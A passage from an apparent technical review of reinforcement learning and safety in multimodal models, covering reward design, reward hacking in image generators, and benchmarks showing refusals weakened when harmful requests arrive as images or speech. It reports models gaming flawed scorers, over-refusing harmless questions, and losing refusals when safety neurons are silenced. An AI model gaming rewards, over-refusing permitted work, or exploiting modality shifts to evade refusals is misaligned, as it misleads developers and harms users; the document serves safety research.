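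One remedy is to score the parts separately. In *From "What" to "How"*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a unified model that generates images as discrete codes, to write layout constraints and then a detailed description before generating the image. The text tokens get an advantage based on a reward for preserving the prompt's content, and the image tokens get one based on a reward for matching the description. Both advantages also include a shared reward for how well the image fits the original prompt. On GenEval, a test of whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, the model scored 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the original Janus-Pro-7B and 0.79 for T2I-R1, an earlier method that also has the model reason before drawing. Part of that gain may come from planning the layout first, so these scores don't isolate the effect of separate advantages.

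The text reward is also easy to satisfy. A small language model answers questions about the prompt using only the description, and the reward counts how many words match the expected answers, so a description that just repeats the prompt would score well.

### When a picture has no token probabilities

GRPO requires the probability of each step of an answer. A discrete image code has a probability, just as a word does. Bagel, another unified model, generates text token by token but generates images by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. At each step, the model predicts a velocity, the direction to move a noisy image to turn it into a picture. The same noise always leads to the same picture, so the image steps have no probabilities for GRPO to raise or lower.

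Liu and colleagues solve this with an earlier method, Flow-GRPO, which adds a little random noise during some of the steps. Each of these steps is then a draw from a bell curve centred near the model's prediction, and training can compute its probability. In their method, UniGRPO, Bagel first writes some reasoning about the prompt and then generates the image. A reward model scores only the finished image, and the same advantage applies to the reasoning and the denoising steps. The full objective is

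$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{flow}}, \qquad \lambda = 1 .$$

The first term averages over text tokens and the second over denoising steps, so an image generated in many steps no longer outweighs a short text.

But the reasoning still gets credit for a good picture whether or not it helped. In one published example, the prompt describes a boy holding a piece of wood while a girl draws on it. The model wrote its reasoning as if the picture already existed, calling it accurate and concluding that "no alterations are necessary". The team describes the trained model's reasoning as purposeful, but acknowledges that good images can follow flawed reasoning.

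The method's other main change concerns the penalty for drift. For a noisy step, the usual penalty works out to be proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert v_\theta - v_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $v_\theta$ and $v_{\text{ref}}$ are the velocities predicted by the model in training and the reference model, and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise. Doubling the noise cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the model can drift cheaply wherever the noise is high. Liu and colleagues drop the division by $\sigma^2$. In their comparison, training without any penalty first raised and then lowered the reward on held-out prompts, and the images became oversaturated. With the usual penalty, grid-like patterns appeared by step 250. With the new one, training stayed stable and the textures looked realistic.

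*CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains Bagel to answer questions about blurred or otherwise damaged photographs. The model can answer directly, or it can first generate a clearer version of the photograph and reason from that. The paper's interleaved GRPO applies one advantage to all the text tokens and to one randomly chosen denoising step out of 30, which keeps the computation manageable. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct (75%), the decision to generate an image (15%) and format (10%), but the generated image itself is not scored.

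On six benchmarks with heavily damaged images, Bagel's average score rose from 59.6 to 63.0 with supervised fine-tuning and to 65.0 with interleaved GRPO. A version trained only to reason in text stayed at 59.6, so the generated images seem to have helped.

The reward for deciding whether to generate an image is positive when the model generates one and answers correctly, negative when it skips the image and answers wrongly, and zero otherwise. Whether the answer is right or wrong, this part of the reward is therefore always higher if the model generates an image, even though the team wants it to do so only when it needs one.

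### Reinforcement learning on discrete codes

LongCat-Next needs no added noise because its image codes already have probabilities. *LongCat-Next* gives the objective as a weighted sum over the eight levels of the quantizer:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=1}^{8} w_l \min\big(r_t^{(l)} \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t^{(l)}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right].$$

All eight codes at an image position share the advantage, but the weights $w_l$ let the team emphasize some levels over others.

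The team had serious trouble with a different task, in which the model writes long text answers about images. One copy of the model generated the answers and another computed the updates, and small numerical differences between them occasionally became large. A token could have a probability above 0.4 in the first copy and only 0.01 in the second, while the probabilities of other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001. Everything after such a token became unreliable. Training on these answers made garbled tokens more likely, which led to more garbled answers, and eventually the reward fell.

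Standard corrections only delayed the collapse by a few steps, so the team discards an answer if the copies differ too much on any token, or if the model was unusually uncertain over the whole answer. The problem came more from the training software than from the image codes, and a text-only model could have it too.

The published gains come from a smaller model built on Qwen-7B, not from LongCat-Next. Its GenEval score rose from 83.9 to 87.3, with the largest improvements in counting (71.3 to 78.8) and position (74.8 to 81.5). One of the rewards scored object counts, colours, positions and attributes, which are nearly the same things GenEval tests, so these results mostly show that the model learned what it was trained on. The gains in image understanding were broader. Accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, rose from 66.0% to 72.5%.

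### Updating one part or the whole backbone

Developers can also limit what reinforcement learning changes. According to An and colleagues, the Qwen team applied preference training only to the Talker of Qwen2.5-Omni, the part that turns text into speech. They ranked speech samples by mispronounced words and misplaced pauses, then trained with DPO. The Thinker, which chooses the words, did not change, so this training could not make the model more or less willing to answer questions.

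An and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on early-fusion models "necessarily expands to the full backbone", because all modalities share one softmax and no part of the output can change without affecting the rest. They also see an advantage in this, since a reward for a picture can improve the words that led to it.

The argument is weaker than it sounds. In a softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

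$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{e^{s_a}/Z}{e^{s_b}/Z} = e^{s_a - s_b} .$$

The softmax divides every token's exponentiated score by the same sum $Z$, which cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities. Training that changes only the output weights for image codes can therefore make the model more or less likely to start an image, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two words in a text reply. Image training can change those relative probabilities through the layers below the softmax, which text and images share, but developers can freeze these layers.

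The roadmap itself includes a counterexample, the early-fusion model AnyGPT. Its supervised fine-tuning kept the language backbone frozen and trained only the input and output layers for the new modalities. The same weights could also be frozen during reinforcement learning. LongCat-Next doesn't fit the argument either, because its image codes have their own output network.

So a narrow update is possible, although it may be less effective. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on Bagel's text, on its images and on both. Their alignment score is the share of details in the prompt that a vision-language model finds in the image:

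| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Alignment score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.808 | 0.88 |
| Images only | 0.821 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.90 |

Training both worked best, but it beat the better of the two narrow methods by only about 0.02 on each test, and the alignment score comes from 150 prompts. Bagel's image outputs also don't pass through a softmax, so a fully discrete model might behave differently.

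Both tests measure only images, so neither would detect a change in how the model handles ordinary conversation, including what it refuses. Such a change is the main risk of updating shared weights to improve image generation. A developer who trains the whole backbone should therefore repeat the text-only safety tests afterwards, even if every reward concerned images.

### Emu3.5's reward system

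*Emu3.5* describes reinforcement learning across several tasks at once, which the team presents as the first of its kind at large scale. Some scorers apply to generation tasks in general, and others only to particular tasks:

| Scorer | Used for | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | General | An image that matches the text |
| Vision-language model | General | An image that follows the prompt accurately |
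| Aesthetic scorers | General | Visual appeal |
| Text recognition and layout | Images containing text | Correct, well-placed words |
| Face detection and identification | Images based on a photograph of a person | A face that stays recognizable |
| Vision-language model | Stories and reasoning | Consistency |

The team rescales each scorer's rewards to between 1 and 10 before combining them, so that a scorer with large numbers doesn't dominate. One scorer can still have more influence if its rewards vary more within a group. If one scorer's rewards range from 2 to 9 and another's only from 6 to 7, the first will mostly determine which answers get a positive advantage.

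For each task, the team selected about 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data and added 1,000 samples of human feedback. The model generated eight answers per prompt, and training went through all the prompts once, with tasks mixed in each batch. A separate stage then used another 58,000 prompts for editing and combining images and 50,000 for generating images from text.

During the mixed training, the mean reward rose from about 4.5 to above 7.1. The team says that combining many rewards "naturally avoids hacking into a single reward". The rise can't establish that, because successful hacking would also raise the mean. The mean can also hide losses. If three of five equally weighted scores rose by 5 points and the other two fell by 1, the mean would still rise by 2.6.

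Benchmarks that were not part of the reward are better evidence, and Emu3.5 does well on many of them. On the English version of OneIG-Bench, which tests image generation, it has the highest scores of 15 models for following the prompt (0.902) and for rendering text (0.994). It also ties for the lowest diversity score (0.151). Reinforcement learning can reduce variety by pushing a model towards the outputs that earn the highest reward. But these results are for the finished model, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning caused the low diversity or the high scores.

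*Emu3.5* doesn't name any scorers for safety, but it gives its scorers as examples, so there may have been others, and some of the human feedback may have been about harmful content. The four kinds of image rewards in *LongCat-Next* cover object attributes, text in images, agreement with the prompt and image quality, but not safety. With rewards like these, a refusal produces no image and would presumably score near the bottom of its group of samples. If the training prompts include harmful requests, reinforcement learning then teaches the model to comply with them as accurately as possible.

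### Bear heads and bright colours

Reward hacking means that a model gets higher scores while getting worse at what the developers wanted. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied it in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro. They trained each version for about 3,000 steps with different rewards and tracked its scores from scorers that were not used in the training. The rewards were HPS, which predicts human preferences between images; Grounding DINO, which detects whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a multimodal language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

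Each reward improved the scores most similar to it and often lowered others. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and the smaller model's scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The other two rewards led to plain scenes with an object in the middle. All the rewards, including the combination, allowed structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

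To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images in which one image had such an error and the other didn't, and checked which image each scorer preferred:

| Scorer | Prefers the sound image | Tie | Prefers the flawed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
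| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS performs close to chance, and Aesthetic Score gives the flawed image the higher score more often than not. Grounding DINO and ORM usually score both images the same, but when their scores differ, they are right about three times out of four. Training with a scorer that misses errors leaves them uncorrected, and training with one that scores flawed images higher reinforces the errors. LongCat-Next rewarded image quality with scorers from the HPS, Aesthetic Score and UnifiedReward families.

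The last row is the team's own remedy. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic errors, and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. The team then added this reward to the others and had GPT-4o rate the realism of images from the WISE benchmark:

| Reward in training | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
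|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Adding ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, though it usually lowered aesthetic scores when HPS was part of the reward. In the 1B model, every reward made the images more realistic than before training, even without ArtifactReward. The loss of realism associated with reward hacking appeared only in the 7B model, when HPS or Grounding DINO was used alone. One explanation is that the 1B model's images were so poor at first that even a flawed reward could improve them, while the 7B model's images were good enough that it could make them worse. If so, a reward that works in an experiment on a small model may make a better model worse.

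### More scorers, earlier scores or a teacher

Combining rewards helps when the scorers make different mistakes. In both models, HPS and Grounding DINO together did better than either alone, but neither reliably detects a duplicated limb, so the combination doesn't either. T2I-R1, which uses four scorers, had the same weakness, and adding ArtifactReward raised its realism score from 0.59 to 0.65 in the 7B model. A developer therefore gains more from finding out what the existing scorers miss than from adding another of the same kind.

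Process rewards score the intermediate steps as well as the result. Liu and colleagues propose using them to check a model's reasoning before it generates an image. An and colleagues recommend them for answers about images, where a reward for the final answer is the same whether the model misread a chart or miscalculated with the right numbers. Process rewards assign credit more precisely, but the scorer is another model, and training can exploit its mistakes.

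On-policy distillation replaces the scorer with a teacher model. The student generates an answer, and the teacher supplies a probability for each token in it. An and colleagues give the advantage of token $t$ as

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})},$$

which training treats as a fixed number. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.3, the advantage is about 0.69. If the teacher gives 0.1 and the student 0.4, it is about −1.39. Each token gets its own signal, so correct instructions next to a wrong drawing no longer share its penalty.

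Distillation is also meant to address the tendency of separate rounds of reinforcement learning for mathematics, programming or safety to undo one another's gains. Developers can train a specialist for each skill and then teach one student from all of them. An and colleagues describe MiMo-V2.5 as the first publicly reported use of this approach in a native multimodal model. Its developers also add an ordinary reward for the final result, so that the student can surpass its teachers, and include a frozen copy of the student among the teachers to limit drift.

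MiMo-V2.5 takes in images, audio and video but writes only text, so it doesn't show how well distillation works for image or speech tokens. The teachers are also trained with reinforcement learning. If a teacher learned to draw oversaturated pictures because its scorer rated them highly, it will give high probabilities to the tokens for such pictures, and the student will learn to draw them too.

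## Whether refusals learned in text carry over to images and sound

Most multimodal models start from a language model, and some of those language models have already learned to refuse harmful requests. Researchers make three claims about what happens to these refusals, and each claim needs its own test:

- Refusals learned in text do not extend to images and sound. The test is to give one model the same harmful request in writing, in a picture and in speech.
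- Multimodal training weakens refusals even of plain text. The test is to send the same typed requests to a model before and after that training.
- Learning to generate images as well as understand them is what weakens the refusals. The test is to compare two models that differ only in whether they learned to generate images.

Papers often don't distinguish between whether a model's refusals are weak and what weakened them. If a model that generates images also answers harmful typed questions, its refusals are weak, but that alone doesn't show why.

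### Safe training data, weaker refusals

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest before-and-after test in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They trained LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests, on LLaVA's image data to make a late-fusion model that writes only text. They first removed every example that a text safety classifier or an explicit-image detector had flagged. Even so, after the training the model gave harmful answers to 54.4% of harmful typed requests, up from 10.4% before it, and to 96.2% of harmful requests that included an image. Its other language abilities hardly changed.

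The model also stopped refusing many harmless requests. XSTest contains questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and the model's refusals of these fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. We can apply the bell-curve calculation used earlier for AVHBench to this drop. If training had only made the model more willing to answer everything, it would be expected to give harmful answers to about 53% of the harmful requests, close to the 54.4% observed. This estimate is rough, because it counts every harmless reply to a harmful request as a refusal and the two rates come from different benchmarks. But it suggests that the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as before, and had mainly become more willing to answer both.

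This model never learned to generate images, so a model can lose its refusals without that.

### Uni-SafeBench: seven tasks, two judgments

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, introduce Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 malicious requests, and test 16 models on it. Two are language models, three take in images and write text, and eleven are unified models. The requests cover seven tasks:

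| Task | Requests | Where the harm lies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text | 630 | The typed request |
| Generating an image | 390 | The typed request |
| Editing an image | 229 | The edit to a harmless picture |
| Question about an image | 455 | Both the image and the question |
| Question about an image | 467 | The image |
| Question about an image | 454 | The question |
| Question about an image | 314 | Only the combination |

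A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judges each output twice. It first judges the output alone, as safe or unsafe. It then judges the output together with a summary of the request's intent, and in this second judgment it can also label a text answer as a refusal. An output counts as safe only if it passes both times. For example, "Open the panel and disconnect the red wire" passes when judged alone but fails the second judgment if the photograph in the request shows high-voltage equipment.

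Human annotators agreed with about 94% of each kind of judgment. A much larger judge gave similar results for the text-writing task but was usually stricter when images were involved. When both the image and the question were harmful, it rated 42.0% of Bagel's text answers as unsafe in context, compared with 31.4% for the smaller judge. It also rated roughly twice as many generated images as unsafe in context, including 45.5% instead of 20.4% for Tar-7B, one of the unified models. The results for the text-writing task are therefore the most dependable.

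The first task tests plain text, so it shows whether a model still refuses what its language model refused:

| Model | Language model it started from | Generates images | Safe answers to harmful typed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | No | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 66.0% |
| Bagel | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 51.4% |
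| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | – | No | 96.5% |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Yes | 87.6% |
| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Yes | 79.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | No | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | No | 64.8% |
| Janus-Pro | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | Yes | 63.5% |

All five descendants of the Qwen models became less safe, which supports the claim that multimodal training weakens refusals in text. The size of the loss varied widely, even among models that began with the same language model. Show-o2 lost 9 points, Tar-7B lost 32 and Bagel lost 47, so adding images need not cause a loss as large as Bagel's.

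### What the first token does and doesn't explain

Peng and colleagues looked for the change in the first token of each answer. They gave three models the 630 harmful typed requests and measured how the models distributed probability over the possible first tokens. Entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Refusal mass is the total probability of tokens that begin a refusal. The refusal margin is positive when those tokens outcompete the alternatives.

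| Model | Entropy | Probability of the top token | Refusal mass | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.097 | 0.971 | 0.942 | +7.5 |
| Tar-7B | 0.537 | 0.857 | 0.173 | −6.4 |
| Bagel | 2.880 | 0.287 | 0.00002 | −11.9 |

With a refusal mass of 0.942, about 94% of Qwen's sampled answers should begin with a refusal token, but the judge labelled only 27.3% of its answers as explicit refusals. Nearly all the rest were safe answers without a refusal.

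The most likely explanation is that the refusal tokens also begin other kinds of answer. For example, "I" can begin either "I can't help with that" or "I understand that you're angry", and the paper doesn't list the tokens it counted. The judge may also have missed polite refusals that go on to offer advice, but this probably accounts for little of the gap, because it was instructed to count those as refusals and annotators agreed with 97.6% of its judgments of text in context.

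The measure doesn't fit Bagel's behaviour either. Bagel almost never begins with a refusal token, yet about half of its answers were safe. Entropy is no better as a measure of safety, since a model certain to comply would also have an entropy near 0. The experiment shows that multimodal training changed how the models begin their answers, but not that the loss of safety happens at the first token.

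Peng and colleagues also noticed that Tar sometimes produced image tokens in text-only tasks, and suggest that sharing one output between modalities may cause interference. That can't be the main cause in general, because Bagel lost more safety than Tar did, even though its images don't pass through the text softmax.

### Did learning to generate images cause the loss?

Missing safety training could explain the whole gap between Janus-Pro, which scores 63.5%, and DeepSeek-VL-Chat, which scores 97.8%. DeepSeek-VL-Base has the same underlying language model, doesn't generate images and had no safety training, and it scores 64.8%, almost the same as Janus-Pro. Janus-Pro also started from a base model, so it may never have refused much to begin with. The gap therefore isn't strong evidence against combining understanding with generation.

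The question in Peng and colleagues' title is still open. The Qwen descendants did start from a model that had learned refusals, but their training differed from that model's in architecture, data, objectives and length all at once. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they describe "unification-induced safety degradation" as a label for the whole process, not a claim about a single cause. They also point out that current unified models generally get no safety training after unification.

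A controlled comparison would start several copies of one safety-trained language model and give each the same number of updates:

- one copy trains on understanding images;
- one trains on generating images;
- one trains on both;
- one trains on the text of the same examples with the images removed.

If the text-only copy lost as many refusals as the others, the cause would be further training in general. If only the copies that generate images lost more refusals than the text-only copy, that would support the claim about generation. The experiment should also repeat each run with the same safety data mixed in, use several random seeds, and measure refusals of harmless requests. The LongCat team's comparison of understanding, generation and both comes close to this design, but the team measured only loss, not refusals.

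### Chameleon's 99.3%, and models that never refuse to draw

Chameleon has the highest overall safety score on Uni-SafeBench, at 99.3%, and explicitly refused at least 93% of the requests in each of the four tasks with questions about images. But it scored only 24.5% on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of ordinary questions about images, which is about the score expected from guessing among four options. A model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score, so refusal rates are hard to interpret without knowing how the model responds to harmless requests.

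Uni-SafeBench contains no harmless requests, so its results can't show whether Chameleon fails MMBench because it refuses or because it interprets images poorly. Chameleon's text-only results hint that refusal is the cause. It refused 45.6% of harmful typed requests, gave harmful answers to 0.2%, and scored a reasonable 50.8% on MMLU.

The overall scores also cover different sets of tasks. Chameleon's 99.3% and GPT-4o's 94.6% leave out image generation and editing, because the version of Chameleon tested could not generate images and GPT-4o's image interface was unavailable. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image completed all seven tasks and scored 87.2%, against 67.9% for Tar-7B and 53.1% for Bagel. Gemini still produced a result that was unsafe in context for 45% of the malicious edits.

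None of the open unified models refused to generate or edit an image. Peng and colleagues attribute this to separate generation pipelines, which make it hard for a model to decline a request for an image. But the instructions for judging an image in context allow only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so any model that always returns an image will have a refusal rate of zero, even if the image is a blank square or a warning sign.

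A model can also appear safe because it generates images poorly. JanusFlow had the highest safety score for generated images among these models, 76.2%, and the lowest score on an ordinary test of image generation. It responded safely to only 16.2% of harmful typed requests, where poor image generation offers no protection. *UniSAFE* (2026) also found image outputs less safe than text outputs in nearly all of the 15 unified models it tested.

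### Harmful words and harmful pictures

Several models on Uni-SafeBench were much safer when both the question and the image were harmful than when only the image was. JanusFlow was safe 50.5% of the time when both were harmful and 19.3% when only the image was. Emu3, a fully discrete model, was safe 53.8% and 22.1% of the time, respectively. Peng and colleagues conclude that harmful words trigger what remains of the models' safety training better than harmful images do. But the requests in each task came from a different dataset, and Harmon was safer when only the image was harmful (60.2%) than when only the question was (46.0%).

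Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used a cleaner design. They combined each of 472 harmful intentions with three kinds of question and eight image conditions, making about 11,300 requests per model. They tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, all of which produce only text. One neutral question asked the model to list the steps of the activity shown in the image, so the harm came from the image alone.

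| Model | Harmful question, no image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful words written in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |

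All ten models refused more often when the image contained harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene. Refusals learned in text therefore largely carry over to images that contain words. How well they carry over to scenes depends on the model. Gemma and the ordinary version of Qwen3.5 refused harmful scenes about nine times in ten, whereas the thinking version of the same Qwen model refused them only half the time.

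A picture is often vaguer than a sentence, so some of the difference in refusals may come from models not recognizing the activity. The team also selected requests that models consistently refused in writing, so the same requests would probably get fewer refusals in almost any other form.

The third kind of question was harmless and unrelated to the image. When the image was harmful, nine of the ten models refused fewer than 26% of these questions. Li and colleagues cite this as a sign that refusals depend on text, but answering such questions is usually right, and they count these refusals as excessive in their table.

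### One request in 24 forms

Few safety tests include sound, and fewer combine it with images. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu et al., 2026) presents each of 972 harmful requests in 24 forms, for a total of 23,328 test cases. Four forms use a single modality. Eight combine text with an image, a video or speech, and twelve combine text and speech with an image or a video. The pictures show the harmful activity, spell it out in words, or do both, and some of the speech has background noise.

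A model might give a harmless answer because it didn't understand the input. The team therefore first asked each model to describe the input and counted only the cases it had understood. Five language models judged the answers by majority vote, and people decided the narrow votes. If $a$ is the share of harmful answers and $r$ the share of explicit refusals, the safety score is

$$S = \frac{(1-a)(1+0.5\,r)}{1.5},$$

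so a model that never gives a harmful answer and never refuses scores 0.67. The consistency score is $e^{-5\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores. If the scores typically differ from their mean by 0.05, consistency is 0.78, and if they differ by 0.15, it is 0.47.

| Model | Harmful answers, one modality | Text and one other | Text, speech and image or video | Consistency |
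|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% | 0.42 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% | 0.45 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% | 0.83 |

Seven of the eleven models tested did worst when speech was combined with an image or a video. The average share of harmful answers across all eleven rose from 16% with one modality to 31% with two and 37% with three, so most of the increase came with the second modality. VITA-1.5 gave harmful answers seven times as often with two modalities as with one, and adding a third made no difference.

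Part of this increase may come from indirect wording. When the harmful phrase moves into a picture, the text also changes to refer to what the image shows. The benchmark has no text-only control with equally indirect wording, such as "do what the quotation below describes".

A model can also get a high consistency score by being unsafe in every form, which is why Unified-IO 2 has the highest in the benchmark. Pan and colleagues list a score of 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro with three modalities, but this is an error, because under the formula $S$ can't exceed $1-a$, which is 0.72 here. The rates they publish imply about 0.64. Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed at 0.76, is therefore further ahead of its successor on these inputs than the published scores suggest.

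### Where the refusals are inside the model

Li and colleagues also searched their ten models for "safety neurons", single values inside the network that, when changed, make a refusal less likely. They picked candidates that were active when the model refused, then replaced each one's activity with its average on safe requests. They kept a candidate only if this lowered the chance of refusal more than the same change to control neurons did. Other neurons can take over when one is silenced, so the team silenced the ones it had found and repeated the search twice.

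The search found between 48 and 130 neurons per model with harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total, and between 0 and 9 with harmful images. Silencing the neurons found with text lowered refusals of harmful typed requests by 43 points on average, and refusals of harmful images paired with a neutral question by 20 points. Silencing those found with images had no consistent effect.

Models refuse harmful images partly through the same neurons they use to refuse harmful text, which helps explain why some of the behaviour carries over. These neurons account for only part of refusal, since silencing them in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered refusals of harmful typed requests only from 98.3% to 87.2%. In some models, silencing them affected the usual wording of refusals more than the decision to refuse. Gemma refused more than 90% of the harmful images in the search but had no image neurons that passed the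 test, so its image refusals must be spread over many neurons.

The team also claims that text refusals occupy about five directions in the model's internal space and image refusals at least fifty. This claim is less convincing. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, and removing a hundred directions lowered them by 7. Since the effect levels off so low, the method may have missed most of what drives text refusals.

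In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that text, images and speech share a set of safety neurons. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, VITA-1.5 and MiniCPM-o-2.6, which take in continuous image and audio features. For each modality, they listed the 3% of neurons most important on harmful requests, removed those also important on harmless ones, and kept the neurons that remained on all three lists. Silencing these shared neurons in Qwen raised the rate of harmful answers from 29.1% to 45.2%, while silencing random neurons raised it to only 30.4%.

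The two results are compatible. Yu and colleagues looked for neurons that matter in every modality and tested them as a group. Li and colleagues required each neuron to have a measurable effect on its own, and their text neurons also affected refusals of images. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) found a moderate overlap between neurons for image and text risks, which is consistent with both results.

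D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, offer one explanation for why refusal so often fails on images, if models use the same refusal mechanism for text and images. They averaged a model's internal state separately over typed requests it refused and typed requests it accepted, and took the difference between the two averages as a refusal direction. They then measured how far images move the state along that direction in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5.

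In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe images moved the model's internal state strongly towards refusal, and in all three models the refusal direction hardly separated the two kinds of image. Any image seems to add a large shift, whatever its content, and this shift hides the much smaller difference between harmful and harmless images. When the researchers strengthened the refusal signal at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of safe images.

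Averaging the model's state over randomly coloured images that show nothing gave an estimate of the shift. After this estimate was subtracted, the model's states for unsafe images moved towards refusal and those for safe images towards acceptance, so the states had already contained the information about harm. A method built on this correction raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of harmful video requests by 59.4% without any multimodal safety data. None of these studies included a fully discrete model, so it is unknown whether such a model has the same shift.

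### Teaching the refusals again

Developers can add safety examples that include images. VLGuard is a dataset for supervised fine-tuning, and SPA-VL consists of preference pairs. Lee and colleagues tried both on late-fusion models, along with text-only preference pairs from an earlier project, SafeRLHF. The figures are shares of requests:

| Model and safety training | Harmful answers to text | Harmful answers with images | Refusals of harmless text |
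|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat-VL, none | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| VLGuard, mixed into the image training | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| VLGuard, after the image training | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |
| Tulu-2-VL, none | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| DPO on text-only SafeRLHF pairs | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| DPO on SPA-VL pairs | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

The text-only pairs made Tulu-2-VL safer on text requests but barely changed its answers to requests with images. Mixing in VLGuard almost eliminated harmful answers to requests with images but left many to text requests, so refusals can also fail to carry over from images to text.

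The training that gave the strongest results also had the worst side effects. After separate VLGuard training, the model refused almost three quarters of the harmless questions on XSTest. SPA-VL tripled needless refusals and lowered Tulu-2-VL's score on MME, a test of image understanding, from 63.2 to 50.2. Lee and colleagues recommend training one model for safety and another for image tasks, then merging their weights, which they found gave a better balance.

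Pan and colleagues found more transfer in MiniCPM-o-2.6, which also takes in sound:

| Safety training | Harmful answers to text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| HH-Harmless (text only) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

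Text-only training cut harmful answers by about a third when an image was present and by almost half with speech. Training on VLGuard, which contains no audio, cut harmful answers to speech by two thirds. Refusals in this model therefore extend partly to other modalities, and least to the combination of all three, so the claim that they don't extend is too strong here. Converting the training data into the modalities of the test helped only slightly more. Scores on OmniBench, a general test, fell by at most 2.3 points, but the team didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests after training.

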